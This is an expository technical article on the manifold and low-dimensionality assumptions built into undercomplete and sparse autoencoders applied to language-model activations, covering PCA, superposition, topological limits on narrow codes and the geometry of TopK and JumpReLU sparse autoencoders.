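# Low-dimensional manifold assumptions in undercomplete and sparse autoencoders for neural network activations

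## Activations, autoencoders and the manifold hypothesis

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted intermediate layer. Without the restriction, the network could copy its input and learn nothing about the data. An undercomplete autoencoder has an intermediate layer narrower than its input, so it can reconstruct its input accurately only if a short list of numbers can describe the data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has an intermediate layer wider than its input, but only a few of that layer's units may be non-zero at once. It therefore assumes that a few units are enough to describe each input, though different inputs may use different units. Since 2023, researchers have trained SAEs on the internal states of language models, hoping to break those states into parts that a person can understand.

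### Activation vectors and autoencoders

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a list of d numbers, called the activation vector. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard practice of treating this vector as a point in d-dimensional space. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, for which d is 512 and 1,024 respectively. One layer's activations over a few million tokens form a cloud of a few million points in this space, and the manifold assumption is a claim about the shape of that cloud.

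An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input x into a code z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an estimate of the input, x̂. The usual training loss, given in the primer in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), is the squared reconstruction error ‖x̂ − x‖², the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of x̂ and x. If the input is (3, 4) and the output is (3, 2), the error is 4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make this error small on average.

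An autoencoder is undercomplete if its code has fewer entries than its input, and overcomplete if it has more. Minimizing squared error alone is not enough in the overcomplete case, because the network can copy every input perfectly by giving each coordinate its own hidden unit. An SAE avoids this by limiting how many hidden units, called latents, are active. When a latent is active, the decoder adds the latent's atom, a fixed direction in activation space, multiplied by the latent's value. The active count, k, is the number of latents active on a given input. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a setup in which the activation vectors come from one fixed layer, the code is far longer than the vector, and the language model's weights stay frozen while the SAE learns. Variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, some with a penalty in the loss and others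 with a hard cap on k.

### Manifolds and three kinds of dimension

A manifold is a set that looks flat at close range, as the surface of the Earth does to someone standing on it. "Dimension" can mean three different things for such a set, and a circle drawn in three-dimensional space separates them. Write the circle as

x(θ) = c + r cos θ · u + r sin θ · v,

where c is its centre, r its radius, and u and v are two perpendicular directions of length one. A single number, the angle θ, locates any point on the circle, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The smallest flat subspace that contains the circle is a plane (which need not pass through the origin), so its span dimension is 2. The space around it has three coordinates, so its ambient dimension is 3.

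The gap between intrinsic and span dimension can be wider. A helix, the shape of a spring, also has intrinsic dimension 1, but no plane contains it, so its span dimension is 3. A single curve in a 512-dimensional space can bend enough to span all 512 dimensions. This matters for autoencoders because a nonlinear decoder may describe a curve with about as many numbers as the curve's intrinsic dimension, whereas a decoder that only adds fixed directions needs enough of them to cover the curve's span. Terminology varies between papers, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) sometimes uses "ambient dimension" for the dimension of the small flat subspace around one manifold, which is called span dimension here.

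The manifold hypothesis is the claim that many natural high-dimensional data sets lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. For example, a 100 by 100 greyscale photograph is a list of 10,000 numbers, but almost every random choice of those numbers looks like static. Photographs of one face differ because the head turns, the light moves or the mouth opens, and each of these affects many pixels together in a smooth way. If only a few such changes occur, the photographs lie on a surface of a few dimensions inside the 10,000-dimensional space. The hypothesis also offers an explanation for why learning from images is possible, since a method that had to cover the whole space would need far too many examples.

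The activations of a network that processes images can be expected to inherit this structure, because the functions its layers compute are smooth or piecewise linear and so cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the set they act on. This argument does not carry over directly to text, which is a string of discrete symbols. Bhalla and colleagues instead reason from concepts. Temperature, for example, varies continuously, so a model that represents it might be expected to place nearby temperatures at nearby points along a curve. They use "manifold" to mean the curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and adopt the strict mathematical definition only as a working assumption.

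### Linear representation and superposition

SAEs grew out of a different picture, the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as one direction in activation space, scales that direction by the concept's strength, and adds the directions of all the concepts present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is its strength. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, though the term has no settled definition. The best-known evidence for the hypothesis is arithmetic on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", but this evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such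 analogies and below 30% on a larger one. Another argument is that a layer mostly multiplies and adds, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

Lee and colleagues separate a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Several studies have found features that contradict the strong form, including days of the week arranged in a circle, but hardly any result could refute the weak form. Whether a feature looks linear also depends on how it is defined. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time, but they reached 99% when classifying pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis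 Needs a Group Action*, add that a feature can occupy a plane and still be linear in a reasonable sense. But an SAE meant to represent one concept with each latent depends on something close to the strong form, with one direction per feature.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all orthogonal. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%,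 it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at full strength also produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for each neighbour. A threshold can remove these false readings if only one feature is active, but if several are active, the false readings add up and the network confuses the features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would generalise from toy networks to real ones.

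If real layers do work this way, compressing their activations is the wrong way to find the features. A layer of 512 units might hold many thousands of features, and a code of 50 numbers would have to blend them. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, can return at most 512 directions from such a layer, however many features it holds. The activation vector would already be a compressed form of the features, so the autoencoder would have to expand it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the code needs more entries than the layer has neurons, and that most of those entries should be zero.

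Sparsity also makes the expansion possible. Infinitely many combinations of thousands of feature strengths fit the same 512 numbers, but the right one can often be recovered if most of the strengths are known to be zero. Mathematicians call this problem compressed sensing. For their toy network, and under a technical condition on its weights, Elhage and colleagues show that recovering n features of which k are active requires a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as k log(n/k). Doubling n raises this bound only slightly, while doubling k nearly doubles it. An SAE therefore relies on few features being active for each input, even if the whole data set contains a very large number of them.

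### From image patches to language models

Sparse coding was applied to images before it was applied to language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field looked for a set of basic patterns from which to build small patches of natural photographs. They conjectured that any given image needs only a few patterns from a large set. PCA did not produce such a set. Most of its components looked nothing like the responses of known cells in the visual cortex, and the few that captured the most variance gave only blurry reconstructions. Their own method minimised squared error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients, and produced localised, oriented edges at various scales, much like the preferred stimuli of the cortex's simple cells.

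That experiment used 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels, so the code had fewer elements than the input had pixels, although the method allowed for wider codes. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, then studied overcomplete codes, which they defined as those with more elements than the effective dimensionality of the input space. Work on SAEs usually compares the code with the width of the layer instead. If activations occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has units, an SAE with eight latents per unit is overcomplete by a factor much larger than eight under the 1997 definition.

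The best-known success of undercomplete autoencoders came in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov trained a deep network whose layers shrank to a bottleneck of 30 units and then widened again. Its 30-number code gave a smaller reconstruction error than the first 30 principal components. No linear autoencoder with a 30-unit bottleneck can have a smaller error than PCA, so the improvement came from the network's nonlinearity.

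Work on superposition led researchers to apply sparse coding to language models. In a comment published alongside *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a one-layer SAE trained on sparse mixtures of known features recovered directions almost identical to the originals. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or had not trained for long enough.

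Two larger studies followed in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia activations. To score each latent, they asked a language model to describe it from examples and then predict, from the description alone, where else it would be active. On average, the latents scored higher than principal components, random directions or the layer's own coordinates, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They focused on a run with 4,096 latents and judged the typical latent to be interpretable.

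Later evaluations of SAEs were less favorable. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built on the activations themselves. They still defend SAEs as a way to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for, rather than to detect known ones.

### Three separate questions

Any low-dimensional structure in activations is a property of the language model alone, so a researcher can study it without an SAE, by estimating the dimension of the set of activations or by plotting the vectors for the seven days of the week. The entire set could lie near one low-dimensional surface, or each concept could have its own small curve while the full set fills the space.

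SAE training favours small reconstruction error with few active latents, and it does not require activations to lie on a smooth curve or surface. Suppose that every activation vector in a 512-dimensional layer were a sum of 50 atoms drawn in any combination from 100,000. The activations could extend in all 512 dimensions and lie near no single low-dimensional surface, but a sparse code would still describe each one exactly.

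Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations, so the open question is whether its latents arrange that geometry in a way that a person can see and use. For example, one SAE might rebuild the circle of weekdays from a handful of latents that act as coordinates and are active for every day, while another might use seven latents, one for each day. Both could have the same squared error. A researcher who inspected the latents one at a time would find puzzling coordinates in the first SAE and clear day labels in the second, but she wouldn't see the circle in either until she plotted the latents together.

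## What an undercomplete autoencoder assumes

The manifold assumption in an undercomplete autoencoder comes from the narrow layer, because the decoder has to build every reconstruction from a short code. The loss measures only squared error and has no term for manifolds.

### From a narrow code to a thin set

An undercomplete autoencoder has an encoder f, a decoder g and a code of q numbers, where q is smaller than the input dimension d. It reconstructs an input x as x̂ = g(f(x)). Since f(x) is a list of q numbers, every reconstruction lies in the set of points that g can produce from q numbers, and the encoder only chooses a point in that set.

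If g is smooth, this set has dimension at most q. A small change δ to any code z changes the output by approximately J(z)δ, where J(z) is the d by q matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives at z. J(z)δ is a weighted sum of the q columns of J(z), so the reconstruction can move in at most q independent directions, however large d is.

A counting argument extends this from one point to the whole set. Suppose the codes fill a cube of side 1 in q dimensions, and cut it into (1/ε)^q small cubes of side ε. If the decoder stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, it turns each small cube into a blob whose width is at most proportional to ε. So about (1/ε)^q blobs cover all the reconstructions, whereas a solid region of the full space needs about (1/ε)^d. With q = 2, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the counts are 10,000 and 1,000,000. The argument also covers decoders made of ReLU units (which output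 zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), because they stretch distances by a bounded amount despite their kinks. Continuity alone would not be enough, because Peano's curve of 1890 continuously maps a line segment onto a whole square.

The set of possible decoder outputs can cross itself, like a figure of eight, so it need not be a manifold in the strict sense. It can also have fewer dimensions than the code's q if the decoder ignores part of the code. Its distance from the data sets a minimum error, since the best any encoder can do is pick the nearest point in the set. Low error therefore means that the data lie close to some set of dimension at most q that this decoder can form.

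### The linear case is PCA

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best set can be worked out exactly. Subtract the mean from the data, and write the reconstruction as x̂ = ABx, where B is the q by d encoder and A the d by q decoder. The reconstructions now lie in the flat subspace spanned by A's columns. For any given subspace, the closest point to x is its perpendicular projection, Px, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

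‖x‖² = ‖Px‖² + ‖x − Px‖².

Averaged over the data, the left side is the total variance, which is fixed, and the last term is the reconstruction error. Minimising the error is therefore the same as maximising the variance inside the subspace.

Let v₁, v₂, … be the principal directions of the data, and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … the variances along them. The variance inside the subspace is w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + …, where wᵢ is the squared length of vᵢ's projection onto the subspace. Each wᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to q. The variance inside the subspace is largest when the q largest variances get weight 1 and the rest get 0, so the best subspace is the one PCA finds. The remaining error is λ_{q+1} + … + λ_d. If four directions have variances 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, a code of width 2 leaves an error of 1 out of a total variance of 10.

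Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that this is the only minimum, local or global, up to a change of coordinates in the code. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle point. However, *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) shows that when the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, gradient training can end in directions where the data have no variance, if the initial weights are large enough and the data do not fill the space.

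For any invertible q by q matrix C, replacing A with AC and B with C⁻¹B mixes the code's entries but leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Training therefore fixes the subspace but doesn't give individual units a meaning. Baldi and Hornik expected C to look fairly random in practice, with the work spread evenly over the hidden units. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, showed that penalizing the squared weights of both layers removes part of the freedom in choosing C. A standard matrix decomposition of the decoder then recovers the principal directions, although the code can still rotate.

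### Curved decoders

The outputs of a non-linear decoder can form a curved q-dimensional set, so a code of one number can be enough to represent a helix. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) trains autoencoders with bottlenecks of 1, 8 and 64 units on a physical model of magnetism. For each bottleneck size, it takes the variance explained by that many principal components as the most a linear model can explain. A non-linear autoencoder that explains more has found structure that no flat subspace of that dimension can capture.

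Much less theory exists for this case. Das, Esser and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes* that earlier results mostly concerned linear models or models without a bottleneck. They keep the bottleneck fixed while the other layers become very wide, and show that the error of a large finite network closely follows that of its infinitely wide limit for a limited period of training.

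The coordinates are even less constrained than in the linear case. If h is any smooth, invertible map from q numbers to q numbers, applying h at the end of the encoder and its inverse at the start of the decoder leaves every output unchanged. One training run might encode a position on a curve as its distance from one end, and another as the cube of that distance.

### What has to hold besides low dimension

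A narrow code works well only if several requirements are met, and each can fail separately. The data must have few intrinsic dimensions, and the maps to and from the code must not change too abruptly. Since the same decoder reconstructs every input, all the data must lie near the single set of outputs it can produce. Each entry of the code must also act as a coordinate for every input.

A circle of radius r has intrinsic dimension 1, but a continuous encoder and decoder with a one-number code must reconstruct at least one of its points with an error of r or more. Let f(θ) be the code at angle θ, and consider the difference f(θ) − f(θ + π). Increasing θ by π reverses the sign of this difference, so by continuity it must be zero at some angle. At that angle, two opposite points share a code and receive the same reconstruction. They are 2r apart, so the reconstruction must be at least r away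 from one of them.

Kvalheim and Sontag (2023), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, prove a general version of this result for any closed surface whose dimension equals the code's width. The worst error is at least the surface's reach. The reach is the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. A circle of radius r has reach r, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle.

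The average error can still be tiny. The encoder can spread all but a very short arc of the circle along a line, so that the decoder can reconstruct that part exactly, and map the short arc back across the line from one end to the other. If the arc holds 1% of the data, the mean squared error is at most 0.04r², since no two points on the circle are more than 2r apart. One principal component leaves an error of 0.5r². The gap between average and worst-case error matters when physicists use high reconstruction error to detect unusual particle collisions. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) warns that some badly reconstructed inputs are ordinary ones that lie where the autoencoder had to cut the data.

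The circle meets every requirement except that a single set of coordinates must cover it. Geometers describe such shapes with several overlapping coordinate systems, called charts. Yamaç, Duman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces*, cover a circle with four charts. The upper and lower halves use the horizontal coordinate, and the left and right halves use the vertical one. An undercomplete autoencoder has only one chart. Adding a second number to the code solves the problem, since the circle fits in a plane, but the code is then wider than the circle's intrinsic dimension of one. Seven separate points on a circle, such as the days of the week, can be reconstructed exactly from one number, but the circle is cut between two neighbouring days, which end up at opposite ends of the code.

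Kvalheim and Sontag also show that a code of width q can reconstruct data lying on finitely many separate surfaces, each of dimension at most q, as accurately as desired for all but an arbitrarily small part of the data. They tested this on two linked circles in three-dimensional space, with 500 points on each. The encoder and decoder each had three hidden layers of 128 units, with a single unit between them. In the run they describe in most detail, the network cut both circles open and placed them on the same number line, with small errors everywhere except near the two cuts. Other runs gave different results, and in one the code broke up part of a circle that could have stayed in one piece.

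So "one surface" is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because a single decoder can represent several disconnected pieces. But the rough size of the code's one number now indicates which circle the point is on, and its exact value gives the position on that circle. Anyone who assumed that the number measured one property throughout would misread it.

If the pieces have different dimensions, the largest dimension determines how wide the bottleneck must be. For a curve and a two-dimensional sheet, a smooth and accurate code needs at least two numbers, although the curve needs only one. If only 1% of the data lie on the sheet, a one-number code might still have a small average error while reconstructing the whole sheet badly. PCA can need an even wider bottleneck. It needs three components for a flat sheet and a straight line at right angles to it, although neither piece has more than two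 dimensions.

The limit on dimension is a weak constraint unless the autoencoder must also be smooth. Suppose the data points are spread evenly over a square of side 1, and cut the square into 100 thin horizontal strips. A decoder can trace a path back and forth along the strips, so that one number gives both the strip and the position along it. Every point then lies within 0.005 of the path. The encoder has to change rapidly near the edges of the strips, but the bands where it does so can be arbitrarily thin. A one-number code can therefore reconstruct two-dimensional data with a small average error, and a zigzag through more dimensions would work in the same way. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Autoencoding Dynamics*, prove that when the code is narrower than the data's dimension, the worst error on any patch of the surface stays above a positive minimum. Their earlier paper notes that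 a limit on how quickly the reconstruction can change would also set a minimum size for the badly reconstructed region. Without such a limit, low average error at width q is weak evidence of the data's dimension.

Training on finite data makes this worse, because a flexible enough curve can pass through every training point. The error has to be measured on new data, and even then it depends on both the shape of the data and the kinds of surface the network can learn.

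In the last case, which superposition suggests, each input combines a few features from a very large set. A small example has three features at right angles, with exactly one active at a time. The data then lie on three lines through the origin, and if the features are equally common and equally variable, one principal component leaves two thirds of the variance unexplained. A nonlinear one-number code could assign the three lines to separate intervals, with abrupt changes near the origin, where the lines meet.

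That trick stops being practical as the number of features grows. In the earlier example of 50 atoms drawn from 100,000, there are roughly 10^185 possible combinations, each with its own 50-dimensional piece. If these spread variance evenly over the layer's 512 dimensions, 50 principal components would fail to capture 90% of it, though how evenly a real layer spreads its variance has to be measured. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) reject truncated singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, because, they argue, neural representations typically span all the available dimensions. They cite Elhage and colleagues' work on toy networks.

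### Wide autoencoders can learn manifolds too

A hidden layer with d or more units no longer confines the reconstructions to a thin set, so something else has to keep the network from copying its input. A regulariser, meaning anything in training that favours simpler solutions, can do this.

The denoising autoencoder, introduced by Pascal Vincent and colleagues in 2008, receives a corrupted copy of each training point and learns to output the clean original. If the data lie near a low-dimensional manifold, such as a curve, in a high-dimensional space, nearly all directions lead off the manifold. Random noise therefore mostly pushes points away from it, and the autoencoder minimizes its error by moving them back toward it. The contractive autoencoder, introduced by Salah Rifai and colleagues in 2011, adds a penalty λ‖∂f/∂x‖² to the loss, where ∂f/∂x is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives.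 The penalty makes the code less sensitive to small changes in the input, but accurate reconstruction requires the code to distinguish each training point from its neighbours. As a result, the code stays sensitive to changes along the manifold and becomes insensitive to changes across it.

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what the reconstruction function estimates. Let p(x) be the probability density of the data, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction. With squared error, the best possible reconstruction function is

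r(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x) + smaller terms,

where the smaller terms shrink faster than σ² as the noise goes to zero. The vector ∇log p(x), known as the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. The displacement r(x) − x, divided by σ², therefore estimates the score. Vincent had already linked denoising to the score for one particular form of autoencoder, and Alain and Bengio's proof removes the restriction on form.

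A Gaussian example shows how this amounts to learning a manifold. Suppose points in a plane have variance 100 along a line and 0.01 across it, and the noise variance is also 0.01. The best reconstruction multiplies each coordinate by (data variance)/(data variance + noise variance). This factor is 0.9999 along the line, so the position hardly changes, and 0.5 across it, so the distance from the line is halved. The function mainly preserves one direction, even though it has no layer of width 1.

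On a curved manifold, the preserved directions turn with the surface. Alain and Bengio show that the derivative of r has eigenvalues close to 1 along the manifold and smaller ones across it. For PCA, the eigenvalues are exactly 1 in the same q directions at every point and 0 in all the others. A regularised autoencoder can preserve different directions at different points, and even different numbers of them. It still assumes that data concentrate near low-dimensional sets, but it does not fix their dimension in advance or require one short list of coordinates.

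Alain and Bengio's demonstration used a spiral in the plane and a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units for two inputs. After they trained it on 10,000 points, r(x) − x pointed towards the nearest part of the spiral and was close to zero on it. It was also close to zero halfway between two arms of the spiral, where the pulls from either side cancel, so a small reconstruction error does not prove that a point is on the manifold. They trained the model several times and displayed two of the best-looking results. Another run failed to learn the right behaviour away from the spiral.

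The theorem assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, perfect training and very small noise. The companion result for contractive training penalises the whole reconstruction function, whereas Rifai's version penalises only the encoder. It also assumes a density that is positive everywhere, so it applies to data near a manifold but not to data exactly on one. Alain and Bengio believed that the same balance between reconstruction and regularisation occurs in regularised autoencoders generally, and they list sparsity among the regularisers, but they did not prove the result for it. Their theorem therefore does not show that an SAE still makes the manifold assumption, though the SAE's width is not evidence that it doesn't.

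### Bottlenecks on language model activations

The most direct use of an undercomplete autoencoder on a language model is in *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), which compressed activation vectors of 4,096 numbers to 2. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, the running vector to which each of the model's 32 layers adds its output. For each Wikipedia passage, they took the last token's vector at 64 points, two in each layer. Their autoencoder's layers narrowed by a constant ratio from 4,096 units to 2. They trained it on 85,000 batches, each with one vector for each of the 64 points.

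In the two-dimensional code, the average path through the network curved at first and then straightened, with longer steps in later layers. The autoencoder explained little of the variance in the earliest layers and more after that. They also fitted PCA to vectors from all the layers together, and it needed fewer components for later layers than for early ones. They concluded that the model's dynamics are remarkably low-dimensional, but thought this might be partly because the task, reading ordinary encyclopedia text, was simple.

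The result is best read as describing how activations change from layer to layer. Vectors in this model grow through the network, so when all layers share one autoencoder, differences between layers and the large vectors near the end contribute much of the squared error. Two numbers can capture the change across layers that passages have in common while losing most of what distinguishes one passage from another. The experiment also used only the last token, and because it tested only one autoencoder width, it cannot show whether three units or a hundred would have recovered much more.

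Fernando and Guitchounts also replaced real activations with points from a grid in the plane of the first two principal components, converting each point back to 4,096 numbers. Paths that started from changed activations in the middle layers tended to return towards the original path, while changes at the first and last layers had more erratic effects. Every inserted vector lacked whatever the prompt had contributed in the other 4,094 directions, so the test shows how the model responds to a drastic replacement, but not whether two dimensions are enough for it to work normally.

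A curve of error against bottleneck width would be more informative. In the linear case, the PCA variances provide this curve. The gap between it and a non-linear autoencoder's error on new data would indicate how much the activations curve away from a linear subspace. Recent studies on choosing the width use data other than activations. For images, *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* (2026) points out that PCA gives the exact width for a chosen squared error only if the linear map is unrestricted, and can badly underestimate the width when the code is a grid that repeats a local description at many positions.

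*Joint Analysis of Latent Dimensionality and Frame Rate in Continuous Audio Encoders* (2026) compares shrinking a code after training with training a narrow one from the start. Keeping the top half of the principal directions of a 1,024-number audio code largely preserved both reconstruction and speech recognition. But at 12.5 codes per second, recognition remained worse than with codes trained narrow from the start. A bottleneck can therefore change how a representation is organised as well as how much it holds, while a PCA curve measures only how much variance is kept. Variance is also an imperfect guide to what a language model uses, since a direction with 0.1% of the variance is among the first that a narrow code discards, even if a later layer depends on it.

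## What a sparse autoencoder assumes

The manifold assumption of an undercomplete autoencoder comes from its decoder, which can only produce points on a low-dimensional set. An SAE's decoder usually has enough atoms that, combined, they can reach any point in activation space, so any limit on what it can reconstruct comes from the small number of latents that can be active at once. The encoder adds another limit because it selects the active latents with a single linear layer.

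### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an SAE with m latents, the encoder first computes a score for each latent,

sᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ,

where the encoder vector wᵢ is a list of d weights and the bias bᵢ is a single number. An activation rule turns the scores into latent values zᵢ, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the atoms in those amounts:

x̂ = c + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

Here aᵢ is the atom of latent i, and the decoder bias c is a fixed vector. A latent's encoder vector and its atom can point in different directions. The loss is the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖², and some versions add a sparsity penalty.

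The original activation rule is ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. ReLU does not make positive scores rare, so the loss includes an L1 penalty, λ(z₁ + … + z_m), where λ sets the balance between sparsity and accuracy. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that this penalty grows with a latent's value, although the aim is only to reduce how many latents are active. If an atom has length one and the ideal value of its latent is 5, minimising (5 − z)² + λz gives z = 5 − λ/2 instead. The penalty also halves if every latent value halves and every atom doubles in length, although the reconstruction stays the same. Training therefore usually has to hold the atoms at length one.

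ReLU also lets weak false readings through. Suppose a latent's score is about 5 when its feature is present and varies between −0.5 and 0.5 when it is absent. ReLU leaves the latent active on many inputs that lack the feature. Lowering the bias by 0.5 would fix this, but it would also reduce the correct reading to about 4.5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use JumpReLU, which sets zᵢ to sᵢ if the score exceeds a threshold τᵢ and to 0 otherwise. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and the penalty is λ times the number of active latents. That number changes only in steps, so it provides no gradient for training the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate one from the scores near each threshold.

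Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use the TopK rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines the rule with a ReLU after the selection, which makes k an upper limit on the number of active latents. Gao and colleagues found that the extra ReLU made no visible difference to training, because the k largest scores are almost always positive. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and k = 64, it keeps the 64,000 largest values across the batch, so one input might use 100 latents and another 20.

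### From one surface to many cones

The only nonlinear step in an SAE is the choice of which latents are active on an input, called the input's active set. As long as the active set stays the same, each active latent's value and each coordinate of the reconstruction is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. This holds for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes an SAE as a collection of affine functions, one for each active set.

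For a given set of active atoms, the decoder can produce any point reached by adding non-negative amounts of those atoms to c. These points form a cone with its tip at c. With one active atom the cone is a ray, with two it is a flat wedge, and with k it has at most k dimensions. If three perpendicular atoms share a three-dimensional space and k is 2, the possible reconstructions are like the floor and two walls that meet in the corner of a room. The point (1, 1, 1) lies in the space between them, so the SAE's closest reconstruction sets one coordinate to zero, which leaves a squared error of 1.

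The number of cones grows very quickly with the number of latents. Suppose a layer has d = 4,096 and its SAE has 32,768 latents, of which k = 64 may be active. There are about 10^200 ways to choose the 64 latents, and each choice gives a cone of at most 64 dimensions. An undercomplete autoencoder with a 64-unit bottleneck has one surface of at most 64 dimensions. The SAE is therefore just as restricted around any one reconstruction, but the restriction comes from the number of active latents, so the hidden layer can be wide.

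Most of these cones go unused. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, which can produce at most 4 × 10^10 different active sets. But specifying one set out of 10^200 still takes about 664 bits, so the code contains a long discrete label as well as 64 values. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the errors of SAEs with different numbers of latents as if the task were equally hard for both.

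An SAE with biases can also work like PCA. If 64 latents have biases so large that their scores are always the highest, and the decoder bias subtracts the resulting constant, then the same 64 atoms are active on every input and the SAE behaves like a linear autoencoder with 64 units. An SAE with k active latents can therefore always match the error of k principal components, if training finds the right weights. It isn't guaranteed to match a nonlinear bottleneck with k units. For example, a one-unit nonlinear bottleneck can follow a helix, while an SAE with k = 1 has to approximate it with straight pieces.

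An SAE with 10^200 cones still cannot fit arbitrary data. If the activation vectors pointed in random directions in the 4,096-dimensional space, the chance that one had more than a quarter of its squared length inside a given 64-dimensional subspace would be roughly 1 in 10^200. So even with the best possible atoms, this SAE could explain only about a quarter of the variance, while 64 principal components would explain 1.6%. If an SAE of this size explains well over a quarter of the variance on new data, that is evidence that the activations are far from random, but not that they follow smooth surfaces.

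That evidence weakens as the SAE grows. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct activations perfectly by spreading its atoms densely through the space, but its latents would reveal no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as k approaches d. For SAEs between these extremes, trained on GPT-4 activations, they fitted a formula in which the error falls toward a floor as latents are added. At k = 64, the estimated floor is about 19% of the variance. This figure is an extrapolation. They were unsure what causes the floor, but suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise or kinds of structure that a sparse sum of atoms fits badly.

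### Clustering and local PCA

Budd and colleagues also work out which inputs go to which cone. For TopK, the answer comes from rewriting the scores as distances. If αᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² + 2bᵢ, then

‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2sᵢ.

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the latents with the smallest values on the left have the highest scores. TopK therefore picks the k latents whose encoder vectors are nearest to the input when αᵢ is subtracted from each squared distance. If k is 1 and all the αᵢ are equal, this divides the space into a Voronoi diagram, in which every point belongs to its nearest centre, here an encoder vector. If the αᵢ differ, the result is a power diagram, whose boundaries are still flat but can lie closer to one centre than to the other. For larger k, each region contains the inputs that share the same k nearest centres, measured the same way.

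Budd and colleagues also prove the converse, that every diagram of this kind corresponds to some TopK encoder. But the regions cannot move independently. For example, four latents taken two at a time give six regions, whose centres are the midpoints between pairs of encoder vectors, so moving one encoder vector shifts three regions.

In this picture, an SAE is similar to k-means, a clustering method that divides data into a chosen number of groups and represents each point by the mean of its group. Viewed as an autoencoder, k-means has a code with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and its only possible reconstructions are the group means. An SAE can vary the amounts of its active atoms, so each region has a cone of possible reconstructions rather than a single point. It can also have far more regions than latents.

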